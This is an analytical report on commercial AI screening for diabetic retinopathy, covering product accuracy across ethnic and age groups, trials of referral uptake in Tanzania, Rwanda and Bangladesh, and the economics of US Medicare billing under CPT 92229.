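The UK National Screening Committee's external review found that three of the products, EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC, matched human sensitivity for referable disease. The committee did not recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation on the evidence in May 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

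### Ethnicity, age and deprivation

Earlier comparisons had too few participants to test whether products work equally well for different groups. Rudnicka and colleagues planned theirs around 200,000 visits so that they could measure sensitivity for proliferative disease precisely in White, Black and South Asian patients. For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, between men and women and between richer and poorer areas. The gaps are wider for all referable disease together:

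| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Aged 30–44 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |
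| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 76.2% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 85.7% | 81.9% |

Three products detected a smaller share of referable cases in Black patients than in White patients, by 5.0 percentage points for OphtAI, 7.1 for DRISTi and 7.3 for Retmarker. Rudnicka and colleagues report no systematic bias by ethnicity, which is true of severe disease but understates the gaps for these three products. Part of the gap arises because Black patients' referable cases were more often mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which is harder to detect. But even within that grade, DRISTi flagged 87.7% of White patients and 80.4% of Black patients, so the mix of cases is not the main cause. Age is also unlikely to explain the gaps for OphtAI and Retmarker, because the White patients were older on average and both products detected a smaller share of cases in old people than in young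 adults.

False alarm rates also differed by race, but the group with the higher rate depended on the product. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients. With an autonomous system, some groups would make more needless trips to a specialist than others.

Age made the biggest difference to accuracy. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25.4% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% of those aged 75 and over. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease fell to 76.2% in the oldest group, and to 59.1% when unreadable image sets counted as referable. Human graders in the two London centres also did worse with older patients, recognising 99.4% of active proliferative cases at first grading in people under 30 but 91.7% in those aged 75 and over. Cataracts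 and small pupils probably account for most of the decline with age.

Deprivation mattered less. EyeArt's false-alarm rate was 41.2% in the most deprived fifth of areas and 37.5% in the least deprived, and MONA's was 14.3% and 11.7%. DRISTi and Retmarker raised more false alarms in less deprived areas. These patterns follow the differences between ethnic groups, since nearly half of the Black patients but under a third of the White patients lived in the most deprived areas. The differences by deprivation may therefore mostly reflect ethnicity and age.

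### The companies that stayed away

Seventeen of the 25 invited companies did not take part. The missing products included IDx-DR, Google's ARDA, SELENA+, RetCAD and iPredict. Of the four companies with an autonomous system on the American market, only Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt, submitted one. The companies were invited twice and had 15 months to take part. Some of those that withdrew said they could not deliver the software in time or that their product does not report on retinopathy specifically. Others said they were not confident that their software would do well on London's images.

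That last reason suggests that the published range makes the market as a whole look better than it is, since companies with weak products have the most to lose from a public test. Rudnicka and colleagues add that the companies that volunteered may have trained their software on populations like London's. But a company's absence is weak evidence against its product, because a company that already has good published results also has little to gain from another test.

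Naming the products does not seem to have deterred companies. Eight of 25 joined the open London study, and five of 23 joined the masked American one. Cleland and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the London study, recommend that researchers publish the full list of invited companies, set the pass mark in advance and repeat the test when new versions appear. They also want health services to consider such studies when buying. This would probably do more than the other recommendations to bring in reluctant companies, because a company that refused the test could lose the contract.

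The Australian study gives a little evidence on three of the absent products. It tested ARDA, RetCAD and SELENA+ on images from 94 people, 70% of them First Nations Australians. Specificity was 94.8% for ARDA, 97.0% for RetCAD and 80.8% for SELENA+. ARDA flagged every image with referable disease, but there were only 39, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. ARDA rejected 2% of the images, while SELENA+ rejected almost 13%, just over half of which the ophthalmologists could read. In a region where seeing a specialist can mean a very long journey, that difference might matter more than a few points of sensitivity.

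### Four products in Tanzania

The International Centre for Eye Health, a research group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, led the first comparison of different commercial products in an African population. The centre's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes how the researchers began with 26 systems and ended with four. Some of the other companies declined or did not reply. The team used 2,068 photographs from 689 people at a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, and trained graders from the English programme set the reference standard.

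| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% |

The more sensitive a product was, the less specific it was. Of the 379 people with referable disease, Remidio's product would miss about 24 and Ophtai about 61. Of the 310 without it, Remidio's would wrongly flag about 92 and Ophtai about 65. Three products found all 93 proliferative cases, and SELENA+ missed one. Sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6% when the researchers excluded images that the graders could not read, so much of the difference between the products came from how they handled poor images.

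The products ranked differently in London and Tanzania. Of the three products in both studies, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity in London and MONA the lowest, whether or not unreadable image sets were counted. In Tanzania, OphtAI came last. The Tanzanian study was not designed to rank the products, but the ten-point gap between Remidio and OphtAI is probably more than chance. The companies may have supplied different versions or settings, and the patients were very different. More than half of those in Tanzania had referable disease, compared with one in eight in London. A ranking from one programme may therefore not hold in another, even when the comparison is fair.

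Accuracy is only one reason to choose a product. Researchers had picked SELENA+ for a clinical trial in Tanzania before this comparison, and International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025) explains why. The software had to work offline, and it had to keep images inside the country because Tanzanian law restricts sending them abroad. The researchers also wanted European or American approval and published results from an African population, which SELENA+ had from Zambia. MONA and Ophtai do not offer offline use as standard, so a rural hospital might have to rule them out however accurate they are.

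### Moving the threshold in Germany

Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR with RetCAD on 1,716 patients at the Karlsburg diabetes hospital, then changed RetCAD's threshold to suit these patients. The patients had had diabetes for 17 years on average and included children as young as six, so some fell outside the products' approved use. Staff took the photographs without eye drops. They could not get any picture for 98 patients, and 35 more lacked the four pictures IDx-DR needs. IDx-DR rejected the pictures of another 438 as too poor, so it gave results for two-thirds of the patients. RetCAD scored everyone with a photograph, although it marked 120 patients' pictures as poor.

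RetCAD scores each eye from 0 (no retinopathy) to 5 (proliferative). Its maker counts 2 and above as moderate disease or worse. The researchers found that many patients whom the ophthalmologists had diagnosed with moderate or severe disease scored well below 2, and they proposed referring anyone who scored above 0.1. About two-thirds of all eyes scored 0.1 or less.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's threshold | RetCAD, threshold of 0.1 |
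|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 1,145 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
| Sensitivity among them | 90.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Specificity among them | 83.0% | 93.9% | 69.1% |
| Patients referred, including those without a result | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases cleared | 2 | 13 | 2 |

IDx-DR looks far more sensitive than RetCAD when RetCAD is used at its maker's threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, RetCAD clears as few severe cases as IDx-DR and refers 134 fewer people. Of IDx-DR's 900 referrals, 571 are patients it has no result for, and eye drops might have made many of these referrals unnecessary. Poschkamp and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 52.7% for IDx-DR across all 1,716 patients, but that figure counts everyone without a result as a missed case, while a clinic that follows the product's instructions would refer them.

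Poschkamp and colleagues chose and tested the threshold on the same patients, so the result at 0.1 is probably somewhat optimistic. They warn that 0.1 suits their own patients and may be wrong elsewhere. They advise clinics to set the threshold on a representative sample before screening starts and then keep it fixed.

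## Does AI screening get more people to treatment?

Even an accurate product with a well-chosen threshold only determines who gets referred. To keep their sight, a person with diabetic retinopathy has to come for screening, get a result, see an eye specialist, have laser treatment or injections if they need them, and return for check-ups. Suppose 100 people have referable disease, 60 of them come for screening, the software flags 54 of the 60, and half of those 54, or 27 people, see a specialist. Raising the software's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would get one or two more people to a specialist, while persuading 60% of the flagged people to go, instead of 50%, would get five more.

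Four randomised trials and one large comparison of clinics have measured what AI changes along this path. Each covered only part of it:

| Study | Had the eye test | Saw a specialist | Had treatment | Kept their sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore trial, young people | Measured | Measured | No | No |
| Johns Hopkins clinics | Measured | No | No | No |
| Tanzanian trial | Everyone had come for screening | Measured | Planned as a secondary outcome | No |
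| Rwandan trial | Everyone had come for screening | Measured | No | No |
| Bangladeshi trial | Patients were already at an eye clinic | Consultations per hour | Treatments scheduled per day | No |

Abràmoff, who owns shares in the company that makes IDx-DR, co-authored the Baltimore, Johns Hopkins and Bangladeshi studies, all of which used that product. Three charities funded the Tanzanian trial.

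### Getting the test done

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the ACCESS trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. The trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two Johns Hopkins diabetes clinics in Baltimore. None had had an eye examination in the previous six months. Half were randomly assigned to an IDx-DR test during their clinic visit. The test took five to ten minutes and needed no eye drops. The others heard a scripted explanation of why the examination matters and received a guide to arranging one and a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist.

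All 81 young people in the AI group completed the test, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group who had an examination within six months. Completion in the AI group was almost guaranteed, because participants had the test at the same appointment where they agreed to join the trial. The 22% is more informative, because the researchers had expected about 60% to go after someone explained to them in person why they should.

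Johns Hopkins Medicine has more than 30 primary care sites and began installing IDx-DR at some of them in 2020, without random assignment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of adults with diabetes who had a yearly eye test in 2019 and in 2021, covering more than 17,000 patients in each year. The share rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the sites that got the software and stayed at about 40% at the others. After statistical adjustment, the increase was 7.6 percentage points larger at the AI sites (confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

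The gains were uneven:

| Patients | Number at AI sites, 2019 | Change at AI sites (points) | Change at other sites (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,606 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| White | 2,411 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Asian | 190 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Medicaid insurance | 295 | +13.7 | −4.9 |
| Most deprived quarter of areas | 2,172 | +9.9 | −2.6 |
| Least deprived quarter of areas | 417 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Language other than English | 112 | +2.8 | +0.7 |

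The gain among Black patients is based on thousands of people and has a narrow confidence interval (9.7 to 14.7 points). The gain also explains why the gap between Asian and Black patients at the AI sites shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5, since the Asian rate barely changed. Huang and colleagues also highlight a 19-point rise among Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, but the AI sites had 15 such patients in 2019 and 13 in 2021, and the confidence interval runs from an 18-point fall to a 56-point rise.

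#### How far the Johns Hopkins design supports the claim

Johns Hopkins did not choose the AI sites at random, and they differed from the other sites before AI screening began. Their patients had lower incomes (an average of $63,400 against $90,200), were more likely to live in deprived areas, and were already more likely to have had an eye test. Huang and colleagues weighted patients statistically so that the groups matched on age, race, income, insurance and similar characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for things the researchers did not record, such as whether a site asked for a camera because its manager was already pushing for more eye tests.

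The comparison assumes that, without the software, testing at both kinds of site would have changed by the same amount. The usual check is whether testing at the two groups of sites changed in parallel for several years beforehand, but the study has data from only one earlier year. The Covid-19 pandemic also fell between the study's two measurements. If patients avoided separate trips to an eye doctor afterward, a camera in the family doctor's office would have helped more in 2021 than in an ordinary year.

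The study counted patients as tested if they had either the AI test or a dilated examination by an ophthalmologist. A patient who switched from visiting an optometrist to having the AI test would therefore count as newly tested, although nothing had been gained.

The direction of the result is still believable, because the Baltimore trial found the same thing using random assignment, and the increase was concentrated among people who have the most trouble making a second appointment. The 7.6 points is a rough estimate of the increase. Nearly half the patients at the AI sites still went without a test in 2021.

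Any benefit for poorer patients also depends on which clinics have the cameras. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that US clinics serving rural, low-income and minority communities lag in adopting the technology. Johns Hopkins may be unusual in having put its cameras in the poorer areas it serves.

### Seeing a specialist in Tanzania

The Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania has had a screening programme since 2010. Staff photograph patients at diabetes clinics and take the pictures on a laptop to the referral hospital, where a trainee ophthalmologist grades them. Patients who need a specialist get a text message or phone call some weeks later. Only 42% of those referred used to attend, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), a trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry.

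The International Centre for Eye Health worked with Tanzanian hospitals to test whether software could change this. Its researchers randomly assigned 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to the usual pathway or to an immediate reading by SELENA+. In the AI group, a member of the screening team gave the result on the spot. Anyone who needed a referral was then told in person what retinopathy is, that it can destroy sight, how the referral works and that treatment is safe and effective. People in the usual group got the same counselling by phone, typically two to four weeks later.

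Afterwards, graders certified in the UK read everyone's photographs to establish who had referable disease. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* gives the results, which *The Lancet Global Health* published in 2026. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% in the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the usual group. Those who went took an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the usual group.

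For every 100 people with referable disease, the AI pathway got about 18 more to a specialist within eight weeks, but 64 still did not go. SELENA+ found about 92% of referable cases in the Kilimanjaro comparison of products, so it probably cleared about eight of the 64 by mistake in the trial. The other 56 or so had their result, had been told about the danger and had a hospital expecting them, so faster results would not address whatever kept them away, whether distance, cost, work or fear.

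#### What made the difference

The two groups differed in who read the photographs, when patients heard the result, and whether the counselling was in person.

Accuracy matters here because the researchers counted everyone with real disease, including people whom the software or the trainee had wrongly cleared, so they had no reason to attend. Suppose that SELENA+ found 92% of cases, that the trainees found 74% (the rate for graders in Thailand's programme), and that nobody attended without a referral. Attendance among people who were referred would then be about 39% in the AI group and 25% in the usual group, and more accurate reading would account for about four of the 18 points between the groups. Accuracy could explain the whole gap only if the trainees had missed more than half of all cases, which is hard to believe.

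Timing probably explains more. People had eight weeks from the day of screening to attend, so those who waited up to four weeks for a phone call had only four to eight weeks left. Some people in the usual group may have gone in the ninth or tenth week and been counted as absent. The 26-day difference in waiting time is also about as long as the delay in giving the result, which suggests that people in both groups who meant to go went fairly soon after getting their result.

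A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of timing better. The software read everyone's photographs, and the researchers randomised only the 275 people it flagged. One group got the result immediately, while the other got it three to five days later, by text message and phone, after people had graded the photographs. The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so its accuracy could not favour either. The researchers counted visits within 30 days of each person getting the result, so both groups had the same time to attend. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one.

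That 12-point difference only just reached statistical significance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a confidence interval for the odds ratio that starts at 1.00, the value for no effect. Still, it is the cleanest estimate of the effect of an immediate result. The gain was larger in Tanzania, where the delay was several times longer and the immediate result came with in-person counselling.

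A trained grader beside the camera could also give an immediate result, as Leigh and colleagues point out, so none of this requires AI in principle. But programmes that are short of graders cannot put one at every camera, and there the software may help mainly by letting a nurse discuss the result with the patient before they go home.

### The pooled evidence on follow-up

Leigh and colleagues combined six studies published before the Tanzanian trial and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this as low. The studies' results differ far more than chance would produce, and they compared AI with quite different things:

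| Study | What AI was compared with | Attended, AI | Attended, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, young people (randomised) | Sending everyone with diabetes for an eye examination | 64% | 22% |
| US clinic, earlier patients as comparison | Sending everyone with diabetes for an eye examination | 55% | 19% |
| US, before and after | Human grading at a distance | 36% | 12% |
| China, two consecutive periods | Human grading | 78% | 58% |
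| Thailand, alternate weeks | Human grading by nurses | 89% | 71% |
| Rwanda (randomised) | Human grading, result days later | 52% | 40% |

*For the Thai comparison group, Leigh and colleagues also give 77%, which would make the difference too small to be statistically significant.*

The first two rows are not comparable with the others. In Baltimore, the 64% who saw an eye doctor were 16 of the 25 young people who had just learned from the AI screening that they had eye disease. The 22% were from a group with no known problem whom staff had advised to have a routine check. People who have heard that their eyes are damaged have a much stronger reason to go, whether a person or software found the damage. Nearly the same number of people saw an eye doctor in each group, 16 and 18.

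The visits did go to different people. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the images, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not. None of the 18 who attended in the other group had it. If disease was as common in that group, about ten of its members had retinopathy that went undetected through six months of referral. The numbers are small, but this difference in detection is a better argument for the software than the 64%.

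Many of the studies in the table combined the software with other help for patients. The Thai patients got automatic text reminders, staff at one US clinic phoned patients to arrange the appointment, and the Chinese patients got a report with advice on managing their diabetes. Some studies also counted people with unreadable images as referred. In the Thai study 58% of images were unreadable, so a good part of that 89% may be people who went for their first proper eye examination.

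Leigh and colleagues' result amounts to one more completed referral for every four patients referred, though they report it as every four patients screened. In a clinic that refers a fifth of its patients, that is one more for every 20 screened.

Outside these studies, reported attendance after a positive result is mostly low. In the Israeli study of AEYE-DS, fewer than half of the flagged patients had a follow-up at the hospital's own retina clinic. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care* reports that 29% of referred patients saw the retina specialist in a programme that used remote human graders and no AI. A matched, non-random study covered in The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* found that patients screened by AI were more likely to see a specialist, especially African-American patients.

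Large programmes do not always publish how many referred patients see a specialist. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, put cameras in 20 clinics over three years and has done just over 4,000 examinations, according to a report from an ophthalmology conference by Bonavitacola (2026), *AAO 2026*. The software's positive rate was 18%, and it could give a result for only 72% of patients. The group made sure beforehand that specialists would accept the referrals, but the report does not include how many patients went. More patients would have needed a specialist because of poor pictures (28%) than because of detected disease.

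### Freeing specialists' time

More referrals help only if specialists have time to see the patients. In Thailand, the sites using Google's software referred almost a third of the people they screened. A trial in Bangladesh tested whether AI software could free up specialists' time by identifying patients who did not need to be at the clinic.

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, randomised 105 working days at an eye clinic where far more patients queue than its three retina specialists can see. Every day, patients with diabetes but no symptoms or history of retinopathy had an IDx-DR test. On 51 of the days, patients the software cleared went home without seeing a doctor. On the other 54, all the tested patients waited for a specialist, whatever their result.

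The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, a rise of 40%. The doctors saw patients with diabetes at the same rate on both, about 1.12 an hour (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on other days). The increase came entirely from the 331 people whom the software cleared and the trial counted as completed visits.

Doctors saw more patients from outside the trial group, who include those with symptoms or known retinopathy, on AI days (695 of 858 consultations) than on other days (421 of 920). This helps a crowded clinic, where patients are already waiting. A clinic with booked appointments would benefit only if it offered the freed slots to other patients.

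The trade-off is missed disease. The software's sensitivity was 93.9% against a human grader, which implies that roughly six of the 331 had referable retinopathy but left the retina clinic without seeing a retina specialist.

The number of treatments scheduled for diabetic eye disease did not rise. It averaged 0.61 a day on AI days and 0.70 on the others, a difference well within chance. With less than one treatment a day, 105 days of data were enough to detect only a large change, so the result does not rule out a benefit. The other four studies did not publish treatment numbers.

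EyeFM, an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses to ophthalmologists, raised their accuracy and referral rate in a randomised trial with 668 participants, according to the Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger. The referral rate counts doctors' recommendations, so it doesn't show whether patients followed them.

### Treatment and sight

None of the five studies above measured whether people screened with AI keep more of their sight than people screened in the usual way, and no other published study appears to have done so. The Tanzanian trial's registered outcomes include first treatments and the modelled cost per year of healthy life gained, but not eyesight. None of the trials followed patients for longer than six months, and retinopathy usually takes years to cause blindness.

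The 2018 pivotal trial of IDx-DR did not follow its participants over time, though Wolf and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both describe it as a test against "patient outcome". The phrase refers to the trial's use of the ETDRS scale. Researchers followed patients at each level of that scale decades ago, so a patient's level can be used to predict whether they are likely to get worse.

The claim that AI screening saves sight is therefore an inference. Treatment prevents most severe sight loss, and in the Tanzanian trial AI screening brought more people to a place that offers it. In the Kilimanjaro photographs used to compare products, about a quarter of the people with referable disease had the proliferative stage, which needs treatment most urgently. If attendance does not depend on severity, about four of the 18 extra people in every 100 would have had it. Whether they got laser treatment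 in time and came back for more depends on the hospital.

Estimates of the sight saved by AI screening come from models, and many of these don't model whether patients go to a specialist after screening, the step that the trials found weakest. A review of economic studies, *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, lists seven models that assume patients are equally likely to attend follow-up after AI and human grading, and eight that leave attendance out. The review argues that this may undervalue AI, since patients seem more likely to go after an immediate result. But a model that in effect assumes every flagged patient sees a specialist will overstate the sight saved. In Tanzania, about two in three people with the disease did not go within eight weeks.

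Larger American trials have started. AI-BRIDGE, coordinated by the University of Wisconsin, plans to enrol 4,000 people on Medicaid who have not had an eye examination in the past year, according to CenterWatch's *Leveraging artificial intelligence to prevent vision loss from diabetes*. Clinics switch from usual care to the new programme one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so each clinic also serves as its own comparison. This design deals with the main weakness of the Johns Hopkins study. The trial should finish in May 2029. A smaller trial, listed by Syfrah, is following 1,700 patients at four primary care clinics through screening and later eye care. A third, described in Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics*, is testing whether same-day results get more patients at federally funded community clinics to complete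 their referrals.

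## Who pays for an AI eye exam, and does it save money?

A clinic that offers an AI eye exam has to buy a camera, pay a software company and find staff time, whether or not any patient goes on to be treated. American clinics recover these costs by billing insurers for each test. In a country with a national screening programme, one public body pays for the whole service and can compare the software's price with the wages of the people who grade the images.

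### How a US clinic gets paid for a test

American clinics bill a patient's insurer using CPT codes, five-digit numbers that the American Medical Association assigns to medical services. The insurer decides whether to cover the service and how much to pay. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, publishes a national rate for most codes each year. State Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, set their own rates, and private insurers negotiate theirs.

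The price of the AI eye exam (billing code CPT 92229) varies with the type of insurer, the clinic's location and its contracts, according to PayerPrice's *Rate Benchmarking*, a price-comparison page. Federally qualified health centres, which serve poorer areas, usually get no separate fee for the exam because Medicare and Medicaid pay them one amount per visit (Medicare's base rate is $207.72 in 2026). That may help explain why clinics in poorer areas have been slower to adopt the technology.

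Medicare calculates a rate by giving each service a number of units for the clinician's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. It then multiplies the total by a dollar amount, the conversion factor, which is the same for every service:

Payment = (work + practice expense + malpractice units) × conversion factor

No clinician reads the pictures in an autonomous exam, so the work component is zero and nearly all the payment is for practice expense.

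Two neighbouring codes cover photographs that people read remotely. AAPC's *Ophthalmology and Optometry Coding Alert*, a newsletter for medical billers, advises using 92229 only when software interprets the photographs and reports its findings on the spot. The rates below come from the 2023 and 2026 editions of Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data*.

| Code | Who reads the pictures | Medicare rate, early 2024 | Medicare rate, 2026 |
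|---|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Staff at another site | $17.35 | $18.70 |
| 92228 | A doctor at another site | $29.14 | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software, during the visit | $40.28 | $46.76 |

Medicare pays 54% more for a reading by software than for one by a remote doctor. According to Corcoran Consulting Group, a clinic generally cannot bill for a doctor's remote reading on the same day as an ordinary office visit. The group's partial list of billing conflicts shows no such restriction for software readings (code 92229). A clinic that photographs a patient's eyes during a routine diabetes check-up can therefore collect $46.76 for a software reading, but probably nothing extra for a remote doctor's reading.

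Billers still mix up the codes. The American Medical Association explained them in June 2021 and again in *Coding Clarification* (2026), an article in its journal CPT Assistant, because of "ongoing questions".

### The rate from 2021 to 2027

The billing code CPT 92229 came into use in 2021, almost three years after the FDA allowed IDx-DR onto the market. Medicare set no national rate that year and left the price to the regional contractors that process its claims. Several paid $54.51, the value ophthalmologists' representatives had recommended, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*. The contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower price, and the Academy warned that this could slow patients' access to the test there.

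Medicare's formula adds up staff minutes, supplies and equipment, and a software company's fee is none of these. The fullest account of what followed is *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026), an AI-written summary of the federal rules that its host blog marks as "not verified". According to this summary, the American Medical Association's pricing committee proposed counting a software fee of $25 per test as a direct cost, but Medicare refused because it regarded the fee as general overhead.

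For 2022, Medicare set the rate for the AI eye exam by borrowing the value of code 92325, which covers contact lens adjustment. The American College of Radiology's *2022 MPFS Final Rule Preliminary Summary* confirms this and describes 92325 as an eye-related code made up of practice expense only. Medicare chose it because the total cost looked similar, so the rate has never been based on a measurement of what the AI exam costs.

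| Year | Conversion factor | Medicare rate for 92229 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not used | $54.51 in many states, less in some | Regional contractors |
| 2022 | $33.59 | $45.69 | The unverified AI-written summary |
| 2023 | $33.89 | $42 to $46 | Estimate |
| 2024 | $32.74, then $33.29 from 9 March | $40.28, then about $40.95 | Published, then calculated |
| 2025 | $32.35 | $40 to $45 | Estimate |
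| 2026 | $33.40 | $46.76 | Published |
| 2027 | $32.63 | About $45.70 | Estimate |

*The estimates for 2023 and 2025 assume that the number of units lay between those of the years on either side.*

The conversion factors for 2024 and 2025 come from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Academy Analysis*. Dividing the rates by the conversion factors gives the exam a value of about 1.36 units in 2022, 1.23 in 2024 and 1.40 in 2026. Part of the recent rise probably comes from a 2026 rule that reduced practice-expense payments for services in hospitals. Medicare has to keep its total spending constant, so the money moves towards doctors' offices.

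*New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports a 2027 conversion factor of $32.63 for most doctors, down 2.31%. Most of the cut comes from the end of a one-year increase that Congress passed for 2026, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), and Congress could still restore the money. If the exam keeps its 1.40 units, the rate will be about $45.70, almost exactly the 2022 rate despite five years of inflation.

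The units may also change. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed dropping an index that adjusts practice expenses using old survey data from each specialty. The Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* describes a two-year transition, with half of the adjustment removed in 2027. This could affect a code that consists almost entirely of practice expense more than most.

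### At how many tests does a clinic break even?

The sums below are for a hypothetical family practice. Every input is an assumption except the payment, which is Medicare's 2026 rate.

| Item | Assumption | Cost or income |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | $14,000, replaced after five years | $2,800 a year |
| Upkeep, training, link to patient records | A guess | $1,200 a year |
| Software fee | The $25 that the pricing committee reportedly proposed | $25.00 a test |
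| Staff time | 15 minutes at 50 cents a minute | $7.50 a test |
| Payment | Medicare's rate, paid in full every time | $46.76 a test |

Each test brings in $46.76 and costs $32.50, which leaves $14.26 towards the fixed costs of $4,000 a year. The clinic breaks even at 281 tests a year (4,000 ÷ 14.26), or between five and six a week.

Because the margin is thin, small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

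| Change to the assumptions | Tests a year to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 281 |
| 2027 rate of about $45.70 | 303 |
| Medicaid pays $37 (assumed) | 889 |
| Private insurer pays $50 (assumed) | 229 |
| Private insurer pays $100 (assumed) | 60 |
| Staff need 30 minutes per test | 592 |
| Insurers refuse one claim in five | 815 |
| Flat subscription of $1,350 a month, no fee per test | 515 |

Whether a clinic covers its costs could depend more on its patients' insurance than on anything about the software. If private insurers paid $100 per test, a practice with only privately insured patients could cover its costs with one or two tests a week, while one that relied on Medicaid, at $37 per test, would need more than three every working day.

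One family doctor would struggle to reach 281 patients. A doctor with 2,000 patients, about 12% of them with diabetes, has around 240 candidates, and roughly half of those already get a yearly eye exam elsewhere. The clinic would need to screen every overdue patient of two or three doctors, and some of them have known retinopathy, for which the software is not approved.

Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, report on four American health centres that installed IDx-DR. All four researchers worked for its maker. Together, the centres did 89 tests a month at the start and 174 a month a year later. Each centre therefore averaged about 270 tests a year at first and 520 later. On the assumptions above, the average centre would have started just short of break-even and then passed it. A centre with several cameras would need more tests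 to break even.

Individual centres differed widely from the average. One centre went from eight tests a month to 95 within three months, and another from 16 to 79, after each appointed a senior clinician to promote the exam among colleagues. Because those two figures add up to 174, either the two centres peaked in months other than the one used for the final count, or the other two centres were doing hardly any tests.

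Mass General Brigham's 20 clinics in Boston did just over 4,000 tests in three years. If the average clinic had its camera for half that time, it did about 130 tests a year, less than half the break-even number. The hospital group may have had reasons other than the fee for offering the tests.

### Quality scores as a second reason to screen

One such reason is HEDIS (the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set), which the National Committee for Quality Assurance uses to score health insurers. Its measures include the share of members with diabetes who have had a documented eye exam. Insurers want high scores because employers and government programmes look at them, and many insurers share the reward with clinics that raise them. The committee reworded the eye exam measure to count autonomous AI exams, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.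 The American Diabetes Association had also endorsed the exam in its 2020 standards of care.

Many clinics could give many more of their patients with diabetes a yearly eye exam. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which 50% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had one. The rate was only 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and among poorer city patients.

The bonus can be worth more than the fee. Suppose an insurer receives $5,000 a year for each member, ties 1.5% of that to quality scores, and bases 12% of that portion on the eye exam. The exam is then worth $9 per member per year. A clinic with 2,000 of this insurer's members, whether or not they have diabetes, could earn up to $18,000 a year, while 520 tests at Medicare's rate would leave about $3,400 after costs. Contracts vary widely, and the clinic collects only if it reaches the insurer's target, but a practice might run the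 camera at a loss to earn a bonus of this size.

The measure counts the exam itself, so a clinic can score well even if none of the patients it refers sees a specialist. An AI exam counts the same as a photograph that a remote doctor reads or a visit to an optometrist.

### How much clinics use the exam

Despite the fee and the bonuses, few patients get the exam. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. In September 2026 Abràmoff put the national share at about 2%.

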